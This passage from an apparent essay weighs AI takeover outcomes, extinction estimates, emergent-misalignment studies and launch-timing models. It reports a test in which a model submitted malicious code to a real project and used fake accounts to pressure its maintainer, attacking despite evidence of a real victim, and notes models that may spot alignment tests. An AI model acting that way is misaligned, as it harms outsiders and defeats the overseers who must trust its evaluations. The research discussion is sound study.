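|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill or transform people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5%, if industrial expansion has not already caused it |

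The figure for industrial expansion starts from the 85% chance of a small motive. Greenblatt then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive, much as human organisations rarely carry out tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. The chance of survival is a little higher than that because some AIs might care a great deal about people, and others might not want to expand quickly.

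Greenblatt adds up the causes and arrives at a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll across all cases is about half of everyone alive. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, for example by rewiring their brains so that they adore it.

Christiano, who gives a 50% chance of billions of deaths, thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a war between AIs. Moving a few days faster would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share of the universe, and people might be in the way. A weak AI might also kill many people during the takeover because it had no safer way to win. Caring slightly about people would do little to reduce either danger, since the AI would not risk defeat to spare them.

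MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. That figure already allows for the possibility that no superintelligence gets built, or that one turns out well. If takeover is the only route to extinction they have in mind, they must think a takeover would have at least a 90% chance of killing everyone, compared with Greenblatt's 25%. These estimates are opinions about minds that don't exist yet, and they can change quickly. One commenter on Soares's post first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, lowered it to about a third after a question from another reader, and later settled on about 20%.

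### Survival without power

Permanent disempowerment is an outcome between extinction and a good future. The reader who doubted the alien buyers gives an example of how it could arise. Suppose an AI assigns −1 to killing a living human, +10 to giving humans a star to use as they like, and +1,000 to using the star itself. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion points, as much as it could gain from using eight million stars, so it would delay its expansion to keep people alive. But it would give them only what they needed to survive, and never a star, because it would always gain more by using the star itself.

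Two AIs could be about equally unwilling to kill people and still leave them with very different lives. In the poorest outcome, the AI boils the oceans and keeps people in a shelter. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its resources for people would be far more generous. If it controlled a hundred billion galaxies, a billionth share would give people a hundred galaxies.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining people to a "terrarium" would be a cosmic-scale tragedy, even if they were happy there, because humanity could have filled the stars with love and laughter. On the total view they are right, unless the AI fills the rest of the universe with good lives of its own. Greenblatt thinks the chance of literal extinction should make little difference to what people do about AI, partly because a takeover would probably make the long-run future much worse whether or not it killed everyone.

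Another commenter objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If many of them would probably survive, it would be misleading to warn them of near-certain death in order to protect the galaxies, just as climate activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies that he has misled anyone, and suspects that people would find they cared about more than their own families if they thought about it. He may be right, but even then they could rank a comfortable terrarium much closer to a good life than to a massacre, which is the natural ranking on a person-affecting view. If the AI cured diseases and left people to run their own towns, those alive today might even live better than they do now.

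People who value self-government would rank the terrarium lower, and they would have more to object to than under a benevolent ruler. A benevolent AI tries to make people's lives go well and may notice when they don't. An AI that keeps people because it dislikes killing, or because someone gives it something in return, has no such aim. It might prevent them from having children and let them die of old age, all without killing anyone. Their safety would also depend on a preference they couldn't strengthen, or on a bargain between strangers that they couldn't enforce.

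## How likely a hostile superintelligence is

Most rankings put a superintelligence that wants to hurt people last, but people disagree about how likely it is. Soares gives the very worst futures a less than half a percent chance, and anyone who agrees with him can rank a hostile superintelligence last and still mostly ignore it.

### Why cruelty looks like a small target

A machine that wants people to suffer for its own sake needs a goal that refers to minds, singles out their suffering, and counts more of it as better. Calculating pi or making paperclips involves none of this. Most simple goals, pursued without limit, would lead a machine to rearrange the universe in ways that kill us rather than torment us. A goal picked at random from all the goals a machine could have is extremely unlikely to be either cruel or kind, so people who find this argument convincing usually expect indifference.

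The argument doesn't apply to an AI that uses suffering as a means to another goal. An AI with an ordinary goal could hurt hostages to get something from a rival that cares about them.

Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of torturers, tyrants and vengeful gods. To predict that writing well, a model has to represent what cruelty is and how cruel people talk. Cruel goals may still be a tiny share of all possible goals, but a model trained on human writing starts much closer to them than one with randomly drawn goals would. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how little it takes to make a model behave like a villain.

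### From insecure code to villainy

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that teaching a language model one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

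Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results from four openly available models. They fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it each of eight open-ended questions thirty times, and had another AI grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on good advice gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time.

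Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, but also if it encourages anything illegal or unethical. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. That is terrible advice, but it hardly expresses hatred. The share of answers that show hostility must therefore be lower than the misalignment rates, and perhaps much lower.

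Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Ten of the 2.1 million features strongly controlled misalignment, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down in the misaligned versions removed most of the malice.

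They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers on topics such as health and car maintenance, and it became misaligned more broadly. In its private reasoning, one version referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. This matters a good deal for the narrow-target argument, because a target that developers can hit by accident while rewarding bad advice about cars isn't small for models of this kind.

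To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and characters who use their power to do harm. Turning up a single feature made one model, Google's Gemma 3, give misaligned answers 62% of the time, while features picked at random had almost no effect. Fine-tuning on the web pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did, so the format or wording of the examples apparently matters. Most of the features that caused misalignment had to do with power and control, and one of them led a model to write, "One world, one people, all worshipping me". A ruler like that would be dangerous, but would not necessarily want people to suffer.

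### How robust is the effect, and do the fixes work?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It was worse in larger models, and in most cases stopping the fine-tuning early prevented it with little loss of performance on the task. Vetter and colleagues found it in all four of their much smaller models, so the results probably depend on the training examples or on how researchers count misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that it varies from question to question. They also report that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards, which fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already in the model.

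Wang and colleagues used just 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to correct a model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths evened out, the model could switch between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

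Training meant to remove misalignment can also hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when asked to format their answers like code.

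They also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the training examples include an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. This worked on ordinary questions, but instructions of a similar form could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. All three fixes reduced misalignment overall, but a model that passed the tests could still be misaligned.

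A persona that appears only when fish are mentioned is very different from a lasting desire to hurt people, and none of these models pursued a cruel plan over time. A superintelligence's training might also have removed such personas completely. But a machine has reason to protect whatever goals it currently has, so one that gained decisive power while acting as a villain might make the role permanent. The experiments make that possibility harder to dismiss, but they don't provide a way to calculate its probability.

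### An attack during a test

Misbehaviour in a chat is mostly limited to words, but in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

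The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

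Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to finish the task. The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. The clearly invalid reasons all supported the conclusion that would let it carry on.

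That looks like disregard rather than hostility, because a model that wanted to hurt someone would not need the excuse that its victim wasn't real. The model wasn't completely indifferent either, since it usually obeyed the instruction not to attack, but it gave much less weight to evidence that a person would be harmed.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack somebody outside the task.

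| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
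| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its reasons are not very reassuring, because a more capable model would face fewer obstacles. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5. They also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have better values or are better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret.

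All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks, and much of it depends on what the models wrote about their own reasons. It supports the fear that a superintelligence would harm people because they are in the way, but gives little support to the fear that it would enjoy harming them. However, a machine that finds excuses to hurt people when its task requires it might also do so when the task is extortion.

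### Threats and spite

Suppose an AI threatens to torment people unless a benevolent rival hands over some resources. It gains 10 units if the rival gives in, and spends 1 unit on carrying out the threat if the rival refuses. If *p* is the chance that the rival gives in, the threat is worth, on average,

10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 9%. With a 10% chance of success, the threat is worth making, and nine times out of ten the AI will have to carry it out. It could save the cost by bluffing, but only if its rivals couldn't tell.

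This route requires at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about the victims. Two paperclip maximisers would have no reason to threaten each other with human suffering, and a superintelligence that had already defeated everyone would have nobody left to extort. The benevolent AI could also make the threat pointless by proving that it would never give in. Clever agents might generally prefer a bargain to a damaging fight, but only if they are willing to compromise and each judges the other's strength correctly.

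An AI might also become spiteful, meaning that it would harm itself to make others worse off. DiGiovanni suggests that selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful could do the same to AIs. People are less likely to cheat someone who is known to take revenge even when it hurts them both, so a taste for revenge can be useful even though each act of revenge is wasteful. Training AIs against each other might also reward spite. If developers score an AI by its lead over an opponent, taking ten points from the opponent is as good as gaining ten.

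Cruelty towards humans is a big step from this. An AI that learned to beat opponents at a game might care only about the score, and developers also train AIs on many tasks that have no opponent. The step is smaller if the AI learns to punish whoever thwarts it, since the people trying to control it would be obvious targets. A near miss, such as a sign error in a nearly benevolent machine, would be a more direct route to cruelty because it requires no rival or history of conflict.

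### People who would want it

Under the definitions used here, a machine with no cruel goals of its own would still be hostile if it obeyed someone who had them, because it would make people suffer as a means of carrying out its orders. The narrow-target argument doesn't make this case less likely, since the person giving the orders has already chosen a cruel goal. If developers succeeded in making AI obedient, such a person could use it this way more easily.

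*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses people who score very high on at least some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and repeatedly watched a film of their deaths. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Both eventually died, but Althaus and Baumann imagine such a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and a way of uploading his mind, which might let him rule for ever with nobody to restrain him.

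Althaus and Baumann admit that their evidence is limited. Historians may be quicker to see signs of a cruel personality in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. Screening leaders would also be difficult, because the most dangerous people have the self-control to hide their traits and can lie in interviews and questionnaires. Althaus and Baumann also worry that AIs could inherit these people's readiness to make threats and carry them out. One of their proposals, according to the encyclopedia entry *risks from malevolent actors*, is to reduce malevolent traits in AI training environments.

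Someone can want others to suffer without being a sadist. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that fanatics may consider it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who may include everyone who rejects their ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as absolutely certain, dividing humanity into good and evil sides, and willing to use any means to win. It attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 largely to fanaticism. It also argues that deliberate killing is a better guide to the distant future than famine or disease, because technology keeps reducing accidental harm and outcomes will increasingly depend on what powerful agents want.

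The same work reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. It counted people who thought that, if there is no hell, humanity ought to build one where the wicked would be tormented for all time, who chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved it. They made up between 11 and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

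Answering a survey has no consequences, and some of these people might be horrified if a machine offered to build the hell they had asked for. The samples were also small, averaging about 180 people per country. But the answers make it harder to assume that only a few sadists would want such a hell. They also count against Bensinger's prediction that careful reflection would lead everyone to the same values, because some fanatics might reflect and still want their enemies punished.

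Fanatics who want superintelligence to be hostile would have to gain control of it, and today they control only a small fraction of the world economy. They are also bad at forming broad coalitions and at seeing the world accurately. Their advantage is that they are willing to do things their opponents won't.

### The few published estimates

Very few numerical estimates of these probabilities exist. A forum question, *How likely are “s-risks” (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI*, asks whether anyone has published even rough ones. The poster had found only an introduction by Sotala and the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk. DiGiovanni and Sotala's colleagues compare s-risks with extinction only in words, and their comparisons include suffering that nobody intended.

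Soares's figure of less than half a percent is for futures about as bad as physically possible. A superintelligence could be hostile and produce a much less bad future, for example by tormenting a few million people and turning the rest of the universe into paperclips. Greenblatt's estimates come closer to measuring hostile motives. He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, and 4 of those percentage points come from AIs that actively want to kill or transform people. Those 4 points are not an estimate of anything worse than extinction, because a quick death is no worse when the machine that causes it is hostile rather than indifferent.

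Both estimates also leave out the possibility that cruel people will control an obedient AI. None of Soares's four cases involves a superintelligence that obeys a tyrant, and Greenblatt's figures apply only after misaligned AIs have taken over. Yet *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics whose AI does exactly what they want.

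## How probabilities and distances between outcomes change the choice

Soares puts the chance of the very worst futures below half a percent. Whether such a small chance should affect decisions depends on how bad those futures would be, which a ranking of the outcomes doesn't show. Two people can rank benevolent superintelligence above indifferent and indifferent above hostile, agree on every probability, and still want different machines built because they disagree about how much worse one outcome is than another.

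### Two invented projects

Suppose a government can fund one of two projects. The designers of project A try to teach a superintelligence everything that people value. The designers of project B teach theirs much less, so they are less likely to produce a benevolent machine but also much less likely to produce a near miss that turns out hostile.

| | Benevolent | Indifferent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
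| Project A | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Project B | 30% | 69.99% | 0.01% |

Let a benevolent outcome be worth 100, an indifferent one *m* and a hostile one −*D*, with an empty universe at 0. On average, the projects are worth

A: 50 + 0.49*m* − 0.01*D*

B: 30 + 0.6999*m* − 0.0001*D*

so A is better when

20 − 0.2099*m* > 0.0099*D*

The 20 comes from A's higher chance of a benevolent machine, the *m* term from B's higher chance of indifference, and the *D* term from A's higher chance of hostility.

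Someone who thinks an indifferent machine would leave nothing good or bad behind sets *m* to 0. A is then better unless *D* is above about 2,020, which would make the hostile outcome about twenty times as bad as the benevolent one is good. That is a strong view, because anyone who held it would prefer an empty universe to a gamble between the benevolent and hostile outcomes unless the chance of the benevolent one was more than 95%.

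If *m* is 70, Pressman's figure for an AI successor he would value, the threshold falls to about 536. B now loses little when it fails to produce a benevolent machine, because the result is usually nearly as good. Being more hopeful about indifferent AI is therefore a reason to take less risk of creating a hostile one. If *m* were above about 95, B would be better even if the hostile outcome were no worse than an empty universe.

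Someone who counts extinction as a great loss might set *m* at −100. The threshold then rises to about 4,140, because B is 21 percentage points more likely to end in extinction. To lower the risk of extinction, this person should accept a larger risk of torment than the other two would.

William MacAskill's work suggests a rough range for *D*. Allowing for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, he estimates that bad things like suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things like happiness. If a hostile machine created as much suffering as a benevolent one would create happiness, *D* would be between 400 and 1,000. A is then better throughout that range if *m* is 0 or −100, but for only part of it if *m* is 70.

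Some people would refuse to put any number on *D* because they think no amount of happiness could make up for torment. Their view violates continuity, a condition that standard decision theory needs to assign numbers to outcomes. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible one is exactly as good as the middling one. These people should choose B whatever *m* is.

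The result is also very sensitive to the small probabilities. If A's chance of a hostile outcome were 0.1% instead of 1%, and its chance of an indifferent outcome were 0.9 percentage points higher, the threshold at *m* = 0 would rise from about 2,020 to about 22,200. The few published estimates of hostile outcomes are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

### How far good futures may fall short

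The example treats every benevolent outcome as worth 100. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that most futures that look good would be worth far less than the best one people could achieve. He separates the chance that we survive this century, meaning that we avoid a future worth roughly nothing, from the average value of the future if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best, figures he describes as close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

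The ratio rises from 36 to 9,801 if the chance of survival is 99% and surviving futures are worth only 1%. MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so the futures people rescue will tend to be worse than average. But he is unsure how much anyone can do now to make good futures better, and concludes only that working on improving them is about as important as preventing catastrophe.

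MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two essays in the series, test the idea on a *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, war is over, and nature has recovered. This world could still miss most of the value that was possible. On the total view, it has only a tiny fraction of the value of a galaxy full of good lives. It might treat digital minds as property, making their lives much worse than they could be. If only pleasant experience matters, people's ambitions and friendships may use up resources that could have supported far more bliss. The inhabitants might not notice any of these failures.

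The two of them suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors instead of their sum. A future that scores 80% on each of five factors is then worth 0.8⁵, or about 33% of the best. With ten factors, it is worth about 11%. A zero on any factor makes the future worthless, as in Yudkowsky's examples of minds with one missing value. The model depends on the factors multiplying, which seems right for the number of lives and how good each one is, but less so for art and justice, since great art may still give an unjust world some value.

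Much also depends on whether there is a limit to how good a future can be. On an *unbounded* view there is no limit, and twice as many galaxies of good lives are always twice as good. A future can then come close to the best possible only if it uses nearly all the resources within reach and uses them well. On a *bounded* view, value levels off as it approaches a ceiling, so a common-sense utopia might already be close to the best. But if the value of good things has a ceiling and the badness of bad things does not, a large enough future with any constant rate of misery is bad overall, however low that rate is, which is the conclusion Parfit could not believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible view, bounded or unbounded, on which great futures are easy to reach.

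MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles between a very good future and extinction to measure how far apart outcomes are in value. If many wonderful futures fall far short of the best, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of one of those merely wonderful futures. They accept that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that it could be wrong to choose such a gamble on other people's behalf even if it would be better. Some people will find the gamble absurd even apart from the wrong of imposing it on others. They must think that a common-sense utopia is worth more than half as much as the best future, so they agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about which future is better but disagree about how much better it is.

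This affects the choice between the two projects. If a typical benevolent machine led to a future worth only 10, A's better chance of producing such a machine would be worth 2 points instead of 20. With *m* at 0, the threshold for *D* would fall from about 2,020 to about 202.

### All or nothing

The distances between outcomes would hardly matter if every future were either worthless or nearly perfect. The online essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* describes a simplified story in which this is true. A very powerful AI arrives fairly soon, and the result is more or less utopia if people have solved alignment by then, but everyone dies if they haven't. A graph showing the probability of each amount of value would have one peak near 0% and another near 100%. Anyone who accepted this story should choose whatever made success most likely, which in the example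 is project A.

The essay predicts a future more like the present, with many parties reaching compromises. AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems will have changed the world and made it more resilient before any system could disempower everyone. AIs may also be superhuman at mathematics or science without being superhuman at everything, and may be easier to trade with than people suppose. Alignment may be relatively easy, but humanity probably won't attempt anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition. The essay only lists these points briefly, and gradual progress does not rule out the all-or-nothing story, because if one system eventually gained decisive power, its goals could still determine nearly everything.

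MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly challenge the peak near 100%. An AI takeover could still leave a future worth roughly nothing, but they think survival alone usually leads to a future far below the best. If a future's value is the product of several factors, a compromise that seems moderate could be worth very little. Supporters of the all-or-nothing story can answer that a benevolent superintelligence would work out what was best and steer towards it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a society could reach a near-best future if most people came to hold the right values, or if those who did could trade with the rest, but they don't expect either to happen by default. Because nobody yet knows what the best futures look like, MacAskill would aim first for *viatopia*, his term for a state from which society can guide itself to one of them.

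### When to launch, for people alive now

The distances between outcomes also affect how long it is worth waiting to build a superintelligence. On the total view, a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, because the future could contain so many people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from a person-affecting view, on which only people alive now count. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without superintelligence the rest will die within decades. Bostrom therefore compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

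His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or if *x* is below about 97%. That limit depends on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Ten more years would put the limit at 20%, though the forecasters were considering rapid AI progress, which need not include a cure for ageing.

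In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make the machine safer, but some die in the meantime. As a simplified example, suppose the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year cuts it to 45%. The chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, while 2.5% of people die. If the risk is 20%, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which only just offsets the deaths. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk has fallen from 50% to 20%.

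Bostrom finds a similar pattern. If the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. If it starts higher, the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because the risk soon falls in the first case and waiting achieves little in the second. If the risk is extreme and safety hardly improves, it is best never to launch.

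He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligence becomes available, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his models, the best plan is therefore to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Adjusting the length of the pause to the system's safety test results is better still. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

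People's preferences also affect the timing. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and taking this caution into account makes the best delay longer. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay.

Most of Bostrom's models overstate the harm of waiting because they make the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so a short delay would involve about a third as many deaths as in these models. At 0.8%, the simplified calculation would favour waiting until the risk had fallen from 50% to about 7%, which would take about eighteen years. The actual wait would be somewhat shorter, because people alive now would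 become more likely to die as they aged.

An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. It therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's calculation leaves out launches that make people's lives worse than death. One reader objected that it compares only ordinary life, a very long life and death. The reader thinks many near misses would leave ordinary people in permanent servitude, for example because powerful people had aligned the AI to themselves. Another reader replied that Bostrom had deliberately set such outcomes aside with other "arcane" considerations. Bostrom does exclude simulations, aliens and digital minds with moral status,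 but a tyrant with a powerful weapon is a much more familiar danger than any of these.

The simplest model can easily include this danger. Let *h* be the chance that a launch condemns people to 1,400 years of misery, and suppose that a year of misery is *w* times as bad as a good year is good. Launching is then worthwhile only if

*x* < 0.97 − *h*(1 + *w*)

If *h* is 1%, the limit on the chance of death falls from 97% to 95% when *w* is 1, and to 86% when *w* is 10. When *w* is 100, launching isn't worthwhile even with no chance of death. If servitude is more likely, a smaller weight is enough to rule out launching. If *h* is 20%, the limit is 57% when *w* is 1, and launching is never worthwhile when *w* is 4. The omission is therefore serious only for readers who think servitude is likely or give suffering great weight.

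In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said the paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as a case for speeding up AI anyway. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that he wasn't claiming it was correct or the one he would endorse overall. In the paper's introductory note, he also warns that the best timing overall depends on important factors he leaves out.

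In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's reasoning would give him more reason than most people to want an early launch, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### What AI researchers expected

Few AI researchers held the all-or-nothing view in 2023. That October, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results.

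| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing much more | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, researchers gave extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a combined probability of only 32%. Most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was 14% in 2022. Researchers had become less hopeful over a longer period, as the median probability for extremely good outcomes had fallen from 20% in 2016 to 10%.

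Whether such machines would be worth building depends on the value of each outcome as well as on these average probabilities. Suppose the first four outcomes are worth 100, 50, 0 and −50, and not building the machines leads to a world worth 0. Weighted by their mean probabilities, the four outcomes contribute 28.5 points in total. Building the machines is then worthwhile if an extremely bad outcome is worth −200 but not if it is worth −400, since the break-even point is about −317. The survey doesn't help in choosing between those figures, because its last category combines extinction with anything worse. "Extremely good" is also a much lower standard than MacAskill's near-best future, and the machines in the question need not be superintelligent.

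The answers reflect opinion in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another survey in 2024, with results "coming soon", and newer surveys by other groups use different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. About 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 70% of superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and 42% of the public. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys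 also differed in wording and respondents.

Estimates can differ greatly depending on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group, many of them junior AI professionals, in which three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that researchers worried mainly about more immediate social problems. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can worry mostly about those problems and still give extinction a 5% chance. The 5% medians in the 2023 survey don't come only from people already worried about AI, since AI Impacts found the same median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment among those who had thought little about machines smarter than humans.

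Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. Projects A and B differ by a factor of only a hundred in their chance of a hostile outcome, so a government could not reliably use surveys like these to determine which one it was funding.
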